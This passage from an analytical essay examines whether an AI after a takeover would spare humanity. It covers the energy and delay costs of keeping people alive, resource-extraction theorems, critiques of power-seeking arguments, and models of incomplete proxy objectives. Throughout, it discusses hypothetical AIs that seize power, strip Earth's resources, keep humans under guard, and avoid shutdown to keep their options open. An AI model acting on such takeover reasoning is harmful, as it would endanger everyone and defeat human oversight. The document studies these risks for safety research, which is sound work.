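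Solar power on Earth is limited instead by land. Panels of 20% efficiency covering every continent would supply about 6,000 TW, or 300 times present energy use, but leave nowhere to farm. If the AI spared enough farmland to give everyone a decent living, it would lose only about a seventh of that power. The farms would still need rain and a tolerable climate, however, which would restrict how the AI could use the rest of the land.

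### How soon industry could reach these limits

Present energy use would have to double about six times to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, nine times to reach 10%, and between thirteen and fourteen times to reach the boiling point. At ordinary growth rates, that takes centuries. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by 1% a year could make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

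AI-run industry could grow much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumes that machines do all the work, including making more machines, and that the economy reinvests everything it produces. He calculates that, at its fastest, such an economy would double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Binder assumes no new technology, and expects better production methods to speed up growth further.

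The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If all energy use followed that path and each later doubling took one to two years, waste heat could reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after 10 to 14 years and 10% after 13 to 20. With solar power the heat would build up more slowly, but the panels would compete with farms for land.

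Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, as a user of the Effective Altruism Forum remarked when sharing Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, as the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series, acknowledges. One reader of the series thought that the production of advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Robot makers are also starting from a low base. They built only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output across all types of robot has been doubling about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*

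### Costs while the Earth is all the AI has

A simple model shows how much supporting people would slow an AI down at this stage. Suppose its industry produces *P* terawatts at the start, would double every *T* years if it reinvested everything, and has to set aside a constant *H* terawatts for people. Only the remainder, *P* − *H*, is available for growth. The industry therefore falls behind one that sets nothing aside, and the gap eventually settles at

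delay = T × log₂(P / (P − H)).

The delay stops growing because people's needs stay the same while industry expands. If *P* is the present 20 TW and *H* is the 5 TW needed for a decent living, the delay comes to 0.42 doubling times. That is five months if industry doubles every year, and less than two weeks if new technology lets it double every month.

Sealed habitats for everyone would need 320 TW, more than an industry of 20 TW can provide. At this stage, leaving the biosphere alone takes far fewer resources than any other way of keeping everyone alive, since the biosphere turns sunlight into food without using any of the AI's machines. But once industry reaches 1,200 TW, where waste heat becomes a serious problem, moving everyone into sealed habitats would set industrial growth back by 0.45 doubling times. If the AI could make food without plants, using 1 kW of electricity per person,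 supplying food would set growth back by only 0.01 doubling times, or about four days if industry doubles every year.

Alternatively, the AI could keep the Earth cool by moving its industry into space. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. Even at 10% efficiency, a tenth of 1,200 TW would lift about 6 billion tonnes a year, roughly three times the world's steel output, so an AI could still move its industry off the Earth under a cap on waste heat.

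Expanding in space instead of on Earth might still slow the AI down, if industry grew more slowly there. Suppose the AI has to expand its industry a hundredfold, and each doubling takes two years in space instead of one on Earth. The expansion would then take nearly seven years longer. Nobody knows whether growth in space would be slower. Sunlight there is constant and far more abundant, but the AI would have to build every factory from scratch.

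### Why delay may be the largest cost

In the long run, the Solar System is a tiny part of what an AI could use. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal or spacecraft leaving now could eventually reach anything up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can see, but more than 10²⁰ stars. An AI that planned to settle all of it could leave the whole Sun to humanity and lose only a negligible share of the energy available to it.

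Lost time is harder to make up. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything sent from here. The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year a year, on a map that fixes the galaxies at their present distances. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about

3 × 1 / 16.5 billion = 1 / 5.5 billion.

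Ord's *The precipice* (2020) gives the same figure in round numbers, about one part in five billion a year. Christiano reached a similar answer in 2013 with a rougher argument, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry by Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. He reasoned that the universe is about ten billion years old, so its slow processes are unlikely to destroy much more than one part in ten billion of its value each year.

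At Ord's rate, an AI that delays for a month loses about one part in 66 billion of the resources it could ever reach. It loses one part in a billion if it delays for five and a half years, and one part in a trillion if it delays for two days.

This calculation assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion accelerates forever. Quanta Magazine's *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker?* (2025) reports that the DESI project, which maps millions of galaxies, has found hints that the dark energy driving the acceleration is getting weaker. If the acceleration ended, galaxies would stay within reach for longer, so the AI would lose less by waiting. Stars would still burn out while it waited, but most will last for billions of years.

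### Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates

Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing humans. He thinks most of the gain would come from speed, because keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down. He estimates the delay at "more like a month than a year", or only hours or days if AI develops as abruptly as MIRI's researchers tend to expect. For scale, he notes that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year.

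Ryan Greenblatt makes similar guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, at a cost well below a billionth of the resources AIs will eventually reach. He compares three ways of doing it:

- **Preserving the Earth** is the most expensive, because the AI has to avoid catastrophic environmental damage. Greenblatt still expects it to cost less than a billionth.
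- **Sheltering people** while the AI boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere costs less.
- **Uploading people**, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might cost about a trillionth or even less.

Neither author shows a calculation for the length of the delay, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. The step from delay to resources agrees well with Ord's figures, since a month's delay falls comfortably within Christiano's range. The month itself is harder to justify, because if industry doubles once a year, the simple model above gives about five months just to supply a decent living from today's energy base. A month fits better if industry doubles every few months, or if people get by on less at first. This makes little difference to the conclusion, since a five-month delay would still lose the AI only one part in 13 billion of the resources. The loss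 would exceed a billionth only if the delay were longer than five and a half years, which could happen if preserving the Earth forced the AI to grow much more slowly in space.

Greenblatt's ranking holds once industry is large. At the start, shelters for everyone would take more power than the world produces, so to keep people alive, an AI would have to leave the biosphere working until industry produced enough power for the shelters.

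The two senses of "human-compatible" also lead to different choices among the ranked options. A human-regarding AI that counts only living people would move them into shelters as soon as this took fewer resources than preserving the Earth. If it counted uploads as people, it might scan everyone. A human-aligned AI could do these things only with people's considered agreement. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would not have accepted it on reflection. By his estimates, preserving the Earth could take up to a thousand times the resources needed to upload everyone, but still less than a billionth of what the AI would have.

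An AI that left people alive would also have to guard against them. Soares argues that humans could build another superintelligence, and that taking them apart would be easier than watching them for ever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make serious trouble from humans very unlikely. Another participant in the discussion adds that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

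Zhu and Zhu put the power draw of a modern AI chip at more than 1,000 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Ten such chips for each of 8 billion people would draw 80 TW, four times present world energy use. If chips were as efficient as brains, the total would be 1.6 TW. Either amount is trivial for an AI with a Dyson swarm, but the larger one would be prohibitive for an AI that had only just taken over.

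### When a month is expensive

The tiny fractions apply to an AI that cares as much about resources in the far future as about resources now. An AI that prefers to have things sooner can lose much more from a month's delay. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.08% of its achievable value by waiting a month, some 50 million times the cosmological loss. Distant galaxies are worth almost nothing to such an AI because they take millions of years to reach. It cares most about what it can do in the first decades, when people need a large share of the available energy. Greenblatt thinks a very slight motive to keep people alive may no longer be enough if the AI loses more than about one part in a million from a month's delay. It would lose that much if it valued things only about 0.001% less for each year it had to wait.

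Competition between AIs can have the same effect. If industry doubles every year and one AI pauses for a month, a rival that keeps growing ends up 6% larger. If industry doubles every month, the rival ends up twice as large and might win a war. A delay of a few days would make little difference to the total resources the AIs could reach, but it could decide which AI gets them. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares doubts that it would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

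## A formal model in which the AI takes resources from the region humans live in

If a single AI gained a decisive lead, its treatment of people would depend on how much it valued them and how much it could gain by taking the resources they live on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of the AI's choice, partly to answer writers who expected a superintelligence to leave humanity alone or treat it well. Frank Tipler, for example, argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would not bother to take ours. Mark Waser argued that intelligent behaviour tends to become ethical because cooperation is useful for so many goals.

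The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the theorems to seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit, so readers can check whether each one holds for a real AI.

### Regions, actions and resources

The model's universe consists of *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the AI chooses an action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the AI's action there.

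The AI also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. Its options in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and its actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. It can always do nothing, which takes no resources. A resource can be energy, matter or a technology, such as a rocket, without which the AI's actions have no effect on Mars.

The AI's utility is a sum over the regions:

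*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

*U* depends only on the states at the end of the plan. The AI considers every plan that its resources allow and picks one with the highest *U*.

In the model, an AI is indifferent to a region if its utility for that region is the same in every state the region could be in. Suppose the Moon and the Earth are separate regions, and an AI gets one point of utility for each telescope on the Moon and cares about nothing else. The AI is indifferent to the Earth because its utility for the Earth is the same whether the Earth is a garden or a quarry.

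The theorems also rely on the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns, at every step, all the resources it used and at some step produces extra ones. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with is a "free lunch". Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Strictly, a panel that takes a year to return its energy meets their definition only if a single time step is long enough to include that year, because each step has to return what it used.

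A cheap lunch is compatible with the AI's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle.

### The three theorems

**Theorem 1.** Suppose an AI is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans. Then at least one best plan takes new resources from region *i*.

To see why, suppose the telescope-building AI has a best plan *b* that takes nothing from the Earth. Let *c* be the same plan with a cheap lunch added, in which idle robots on the Earth dig up iron. The lunch returns whatever it uses, so the Moon gets just as many telescopes as before. The digging does not change the AI's utility for the Earth either. So *U*(*c*) = *U*(*b*), and *c* is also a best plan. The AI might not dig, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid digging.

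**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility the AI can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources for a plan *b* in the other regions with *U*(*b*) > *u*. If the AI is indifferent to region *i*, every best plan takes new resources from region *i*.

In the proof, region *i* adds a fixed amount *u*ᵢ to the AI's total utility, because the AI is indifferent to what happens there. Taking the lunch and following *b* gives a total of *U*(*b*) + *u*ᵢ. A plan that takes nothing gives at most *u* + *u*ᵢ, which is less, so it can't be a best plan. For example, if the AI can build 5,000 telescopes without the Earth's iron and 5,001 with it, it will take something from the Earth.

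**Theorem 3.** This theorem drops the assumption of indifference. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the difference between the AI's utility for region *i* in the best state the region could be in and in the worst. It measures the most the AI could care about what happens there. Under the other conditions of Theorem 2, every best plan still takes new resources from region *i* if

*U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ.

In the worst case, taking the resources leaves region *i* in the state the AI likes least, so the AI's total is at least *U*(*b*) + min *U*ᵢ. By the condition above, this is more than *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ + min *U*ᵢ, which equals *u* + max *U*ᵢ. No plan that takes nothing can do better than *u* + max *U*ᵢ, even if it leaves region *i* in the state the AI likes most.

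Suppose the telescope-builder also gives the Earth 1,000 points if people flourish and none if they are all dead, so Δ*u* is 1,000. If the Earth's resources would make 1,001 extra telescopes, every best plan takes something from the Earth. The AI is human-regarding, but the weight it gives people is too small to keep it from taking resources.

Theorem 3 does not guarantee that the AI leaves a region's resources alone when they are worth less than Δ*u* elsewhere, because the AI can often take them without ruining the region. For example, if a mine in a desert lowered the AI's utility for the Earth by 10 points and yielded 11 telescopes, the AI would dig it.

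The theorems also do not establish how much the AI takes. All three conclusions would hold even if the AI's best plan only put one solar panel in an empty desert.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares get stronger results in a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Every region contains *m* bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X. A 0 or a 1 still holds energy, while an X is spent. In each region the AI can do two things:

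- **Burn a bit.** A 0 or a 1 becomes an X for good, and the AI gains one unit of energy.
- **Flip a bit.** A 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0, and the AI uses up one unit of energy.

The AI's utility for region *i* is the number of 1s there times a non-negative weight *w*ᵢ. The AI can burn any unspent bit to gain energy, and doing so takes no energy.

If the AI is indifferent to the region *h* where humans live (*w*ₕ = 0), and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros in total, every best plan burns all or all but one of the bits in the human region.

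The proof is by contradiction, and starts from a supposed best plan that leaves two human bits unburned. If a 0 remains in some other region that the AI cares about, the AI could burn a human bit and use the energy to flip that 0. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the AI must have burned some bits in the other regions, because the human bits it burned could not have supplied enough energy to flip at least *m* zeros. It could have burned a human bit instead of one of those bits, then burned the second human bit to turn the saved bit into a 1. Either way, the AI gets more 1s, so the original plan was not a best plan.

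One human bit can survive when two plans tie. Suppose there are four human bits and five zeros elsewhere, all with the same weight. The AI can flip four of the zeros by burning all four human bits, or by burning three human bits and the fifth zero. Both plans end with four 1s.

If the AI cares about the human region (*w*ₕ > 0), the outcome depends on the weights and the starting position. But every best plan leaves at most one 0 there, because with two, the AI could burn one to flip the other. The AI sets the human bits to the value it prefers and burns the rest.

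The AI does best by burning bits that it does not value in their present state, even if they are in a region with a higher weight. Suppose there are only three bits: a 1 in a region with weight 1, a 0 in a region with weight 2 and a 0 in a region with weight 3. The AI burns the 0 in the region with weight 2 and flips the 0 in the region with weight 3 to a 1, for a total of 4. If it burned the 1 instead, it would get only 3.

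### A worked case

Suppose each region has four bits. The human region starts as 1,1,0,0, the other region starts as 0,0,0,0, and the AI has no stored energy.

If the AI keeps the two human 1s, it has six zeros to work with, so it can burn three and flip three. When the other region has the higher weight, the AI flips three bits there and burns the two human zeros and the other region's fourth bit for energy. To get four 1s in the other region, it would have to burn all four human bits. That would gain one 1 in the other region and lose two in the human region, so it is worthwhile only if *w*(other) is more than twice *w*(human). When the human region has the higher weight, the AI flips both human zeros and one zero in the other region, and burns the remaining three.

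| Weights | Human region ends as | Other region ends as | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*(human) > *w*(other) | 1,1,1,1 | 1,X,X,X | 4*w*(human) + *w*(other) |
| *w*(other) between *w*(human) and 2*w*(human) | 1,1,X,X | 1,1,1,X | 3*w*(other) + 2*w*(human) |
| *w*(other) > 2*w*(human) | X,X,X,X | 1,1,1,1 | 4*w*(other) |

For example, if the weight is 2 on the human region and 3 on the other region, the three plans are worth 11, 13 and 12, so the AI chooses the plan in the middle row.

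These results agree with Theorem 3. The human region can be worth at most 4*w*(human) to the AI. From the other region alone, the AI can get 2*w*(other) by burning two bits and flipping two. With energy from all four human bits, it can get 4*w*(other). The condition in Theorem 3 is therefore 4*w*(other) > 2*w*(other) + 4*w*(human), or *w*(other) > 2*w*(human), which is the same condition under which the AI burns the whole human region. The AI starts to burn the human zeros earlier, as soon as *w*(other) exceeds *w*(human).

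Suppose the people in the human region want it to stay as 1,1,0,0. No weight achieves this. With a low weight the AI burns everything, and with a medium weight it burns whatever it sees no value in. With a high weight it spends energy to rewrite the region as 1,1,1,1.

The zeros could stand for anything that people need but the AI's makers left out of its goal. A higher weight makes the AI work harder on its own idea of a good human region, which helps people only if they share that idea, so a human-regarding AI can have a very high *w*(human) and still not be human-aligned.

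### How realistic the assumptions are

In the model, what the AI does in one region can affect another only by changing the AI's pool of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this is not entirely realistic, because physics has no such boundaries. Waste heat and the infrared glow of a Dyson swarm would reach the Earth even if the AI took nothing from it, so the model leaves out one of the main ways an AI could harm people.

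The Bit Universe also treats each bit within a region as independent. Human needs are complements, so if the 1s stood for living people and the 0s for the soil that feeds them, burning the 0s would also destroy the 1s. An AI that valued people would then have a reason to keep the soil. The Bit Universe cannot represent this dependence, but the general model can, because it lets the next state of a region depend on everything in it.

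Every action in the model has a guaranteed result. Humans appear only as part of the state of a region, and the AI can predict exactly how they will respond. A real AI might fail in an attempt to seize resources, and people might then shut it down. That risk makes taking resources less attractive than it is in the model. But the model also leaves out the AI's motive to kill people because they are a threat. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model deals only crudely with self-preservation, because the AI is outside the universe it acts on.

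**Unlimited search.** In the model, the AI finds the best possible plan, which no real system could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a system that only approximates a maximiser would probably strip the same regions once it was powerful enough to work out how. They admit that the model doesn't help predict when a limited system would start doing this.

In the model, the AI's utility depends only on the final state, so an AI that values people could strip the Earth, let everyone die and restore the human population just before the end without losing any utility. A slow plan is also as good as a fast one if both end in the same state. The model therefore leaves out delay, which Christiano and Greenblatt consider the AI's largest loss from sparing people.

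In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad restates the model with a utility function that adds up the AI's utility over every time step. Such an AI would have a reason to protect people throughout, but also a reason to hurry. Thorstad's version also lets the AI burn only 1s, so the human zeros in the worked case would be useless as fuel.

**Extraction is worthwhile.** A cheap lunch by definition returns everything it uses. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that acquiring resources in practice can take time, change the environment or provoke a response. Human resistance would matter less to an AI with a decisive lead, but time might still matter a great deal.

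### The argument that there is more energy elsewhere

Tipler objected that an AI would not need the Earth when space contains so much more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply, as Soares does about the Sun and the biosphere, that an AI can take resources from both Earth and space, unless stripping the Earth uses up more resources than it yields. They find it hard to believe that it would, because people have long made a surplus from the biosphere with much weaker technology.

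In the model, abundance elsewhere does not reduce the AI's gain from taking the Earth's resources. Utility adds up, so 1,001 telescopes made from those resources are worth 1,001 points whether the AI already has 5,000 telescopes or five trillion. Whether a human-regarding AI spares people depends on how its concern for them compares with that gain. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources AIs will eventually have. If the telescope-builder could eventually make a trillion telescopes, it would give up fewer than 1,000 by sparing people, and the 1,000 points it gives to a flourishing Earth would be enough. If it could make a quadrillion telescopes, those 1,000 points might not be enough.

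The reply depends on the AI having a use for more energy. If every bit outside the human region is already a 1, extra energy is worthless, and even an indifferent AI has no reason to burn a human bit. Abundant resources elsewhere could therefore protect people from an AI that wanted only a limited amount.

Theorem 2 also applies only if the cheap lunch uses idle resources, and a machine is not idle if it could collect more energy in the asteroid belt than on the Earth. But machines that build more machines would eventually fill the better sites, so the AI would probably still strip the Earth, only later.

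### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that resources and power would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of AIs would pursue them. The third, the one that matters for catastrophe, is that AIs would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

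On this view, Theorems 1 and 2 are true but unsurprising, since they concern AIs that don't care about people at all. Thorstad compares such an AI to himself grinding coffee beans every morning with little thought for their welfare. Theorem 3 concerns trade-offs, and it is ordinary and often right to move some resources from one region to another. Taking new resources could mean putting a solar panel in the desert or destroying all farmland. The theorem would support fears of catastrophe only if AIs were likely to face, and prefer, trade-offs that took enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show this.

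Thorstad also objects that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from the AI's designers, who could easily make *w*(human) large. The AI would then move resources into the human region. It does so in the worked case, but it also rewrites the region as 1,1,1,1, so a large weight may not be enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this kind of mismatch between what the AI and humans want because human preferences are complicated and independent of the AI's, but, as Thorstad points out, they assert this without proving it. So the disagreement is about whether designers can get an AI to value what people value, and the model doesn't cover how AIs get their goals.

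One of the simple fixes Thorstad suggests is for the AI to estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ. If taking people's resources raises the AI's utility by less than a billionth, even a small penalty would be enough to prevent it. For example, the AI would leave the resources if γ were 0.99 for taking them and 1 for leaving them.

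An AI that had only just taken over could gain proportionally much more, so it would need a larger penalty. The fix also relies heavily on the AI's estimate of γ. A maximiser searches for the highest-scoring plan, so it would tend to find plans that people would consider catastrophic but for which its estimate was mistakenly high. Thorstad acknowledges that much can be said in reply to such proposals, but thinks the replies would go far beyond the theorems.

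Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), gives reasons to expect AIs to understand what people want. Thorstad describes telling GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is good evidence that an AI can fill in much of what its instructions leave out, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it really had that power, because an AI could understand what people value without being moved by it. Thorstad recognises this distinction in the earlier paper, which treats moral understanding and moral motivation separately.

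The later paper mainly concerns a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that relies on counting goals. It shows roughly that if an AI's rewards are shuffled among the outcomes it could reach, then under most of the shuffled versions the AI does better by keeping its options open, and so by not being shut down. Thorstad replies that an AI acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. A person who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. If the values the person places on these acts were shuffled, a crime would usually rank highest, but a longer list of possible crimes does not make any of them more tempting. This objection does not apply to the Bit Universe, where the results follow from given weights and not from counting goals. It does cast doubt on any argument that AIs will probably be indifferent to humans because most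 possible goals leave humans out.

### Gallow on randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires could be anything, and asks what it would then be likely to do. Gallow gives every possible outcome a random value, independent of the others and drawn from a distribution that favours none of them. An AI with such desires is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse, so it would be as likely to take people's resources as to leave them.

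Gallow finds some biases when there are more than two options or when the AI makes a series of choices. An AI with random desires is somewhat more likely to pick options that leave less to chance. It also tends to keep its present desires and to pick options that allow more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources, and the other biases can be weak. In one example with three options, the AI picks them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. A bias towards further choices need not make survival more likely either. If the AI gets another choice only by playing Russian roulette and surviving, the bias makes it more likely to play.

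The result differs so much from Theorem 2 because Gallow describes each outcome in enough detail to include what the AI did to bring it about, and the AI can have desires about its own actions too. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to dismantle humanity. Gallow notes that the analysis by Benson-Tilsen and Soares describes outcomes in less detail. In the Bit Universe, the AI cares about the final pattern of bits and not about how it came about.

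The random values also remove any general advantage of having more. An AI that values only the number of telescopes always prefers 5,001 telescopes to 5,000, but an AI with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. An AI with random desires is also almost never indifferent to the human region, because the chance that it values every state of that region equally is zero. Theorems 1 and 2 therefore do not apply to it.

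That is not very reassuring, however. An AI with random preferences about how to arrange the human region would probably want it arranged in a way that people would hate, whether or not it wanted the resources there. And a goal that engineers train into an AI is unlikely to be a random list of values. If they train it to produce as much of something as possible, its goal may well have the simple structure that the theorems assume.

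### Tarsney on power

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that AIs would seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that earlier theorems can give this idea only limited support because they make specific assumptions about goals and situations, such as the division into regions. Tarsney replaces these assumptions with a more general definition, under which an AI has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

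Tarsney proves that an AI with random goals, choosing between two positions, is more likely to choose the one where it can do everything it could do in the other and more. If that position extends its abilities in every direction, the AI is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power could extend an AI's abilities in this way, since they help with almost any goal, but Tarsney regards the link to resources as more tenuous than the links to survival and information.

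Real choices seldom have this form, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict an AI's choice in every case. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In position A, the AI can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of one third. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a probability of one sixth.

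An AI that finds one of the four outcomes worthless and the other three perfect prefers A, where it is sure of a perfect outcome, to B, where its chance is five in six. If it instead finds only one outcome perfect and the rest worthless, it prefers B, where its chance of the perfect outcome is one in two, compared with one in three in A. Neither position is more powerful for every goal, so the AI's choice depends on what it wants.

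The difficulty matters less for an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney shows that nearly every goal makes such power attractive, unless the AI already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe much the same situation when they discuss a decisive strategic advantage. The argument predicts much less in a world of many agents with similar abilities.

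Even near-absolute power need not be bad for people, because an AI that has it could leave the Earth alone. What the AI does depends on its goals. Tarsney adds that one agent's power does not always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can get what it wants only if the others cannot stop it.

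### The argument that remains

The theorems hold despite these objections. A maximiser that is indifferent to the human region, has spare machines and can use more resources will take some from that region if doing so yields more resources than it uses. A maximiser that cares about the region will still take resources from it if they are worth enough to it elsewhere. The objections concern whether these conditional results support a forecast. Such a forecast requires showing that a real AI would be a maximiser with the kind of goal the theorems assume, and that it would take enough to leave people without what they need.

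Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat their conclusion as conditional and say that powerful AI systems are not necessarily dangerous. They see two ways to avoid the result. Designers can give an AI a goal that makes it treat the human region as people would like, or they can avoid building systems that maximise a utility function, for example by having an AI accept any plan that is good enough. MIRI also mentions research on "corrigibility", which aims at systems that behave safely even when their makers have given them the wrong goal. Soares has argued for combining the two approaches, so that a mistake in the goal would do less damage.

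## Objectives that omit or misweigh some human needs

For an AI's goal to make it treat people as they would like, designers would have to include everything people value. In practice they use a proxy, a simplified objective that stands in for those values. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. A proxy can include some human needs and leave out others, so an AI that maximises it may be human-regarding without being human-aligned.

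The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then starved because his food did too.

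### A model of an incomplete objective

Russell's remark does not specify when this happens or how much harm it does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a model to study both questions.

In the model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s*₁ to *s*_L, one for each attribute. People's utility *U* rises with every attribute. Two things limit what the AI can do:

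- **A resource constraint.** A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a function that rises with every attribute. Having more of anything therefore uses up some of what is available.
- **Lower bounds.** Attribute *i* cannot fall below some level *b*ᵢ.

The AI's proxy depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and increases as any of them increases. The AI changes the world gradually, within the limits, to maximize the proxy.

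Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

### Why omitted needs fall to their minimum

**Theorem 1.** If the AI's changes settle on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state.

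The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy includes housing but omits water.

1. Suppose the AI settles on a state in which water is above its lower bound.
2. The AI could reduce water slightly. The proxy would stay the same because it does not depend on water. *C* would fall, which leaves some resources unused.
3. The AI could use those resources to increase housing. *C* is continuous, so a small enough increase always fits within the constraint.
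4. The proxy would now be higher than in the state the AI supposedly settled on, so the AI would not have settled there.

The argument holds even if the AI gains only a little housing from the water. It also does not depend on people's utility, so it holds whether people value water slightly or would die without it. For the same reason, it does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may even be the best one available.

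### An example with four needs

Suppose people have four needs whose levels can't fall below 0, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Each further unit of a need therefore takes more resources than the last. All four needs start at 5, which uses all the available resources.

An AI that maximises the sum of the first two needs raises each to √50, or about 7.07, and lets the other two fall to 0. If people value a state by the sum of all four levels, its value falls from 20 to 14.1. If survival depends on the least-met need, as it does for the body's basic needs, the level that determines survival falls from 5 to 0.

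In this case every change is a loss, because 20 is the highest total the constraint allows. People are more likely to hand a problem to an AI when some of their needs are badly met. Suppose the first two needs start at 1 and the other two at 7, and the AI treats the needs within each pair alike:

| First two needs (each) | Other two needs (each) | Proxy | Total of all four | Scarcest need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
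| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

Until the proxy reaches 10, the AI makes people better off by every measure in the table. Then the total starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their website example, whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

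Leaving the other two needs at 1 instead of 0 would lower the proxy by only 1%, but a maximiser still takes the last step for that small gain.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. It uses compact sets, which include their own boundaries and do not stretch to infinity in any direction.

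**Theorem 2.** For each level of utility *u*, let *S*(*u*) be the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and give people utility of at least *u*, ignoring the lower bounds. If *S*(*u*) is compact for every *u*, then for any incomplete proxy and any *u*, however low, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people with utility of *u* or less, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. If *S*(*u*) is not compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails.

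Roughly, the condition means that if the AI pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and people's utility is *x* + *y*, but the AI maximises only *x*. If the lower bound for beauty is 0, the AI drives beauty to 0 and happiness reaches 4.25, so utility is 4.25. If the bound is −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and utility falls to −5.7. If it is −100, happiness is still 4.32 and utility is −95.7.

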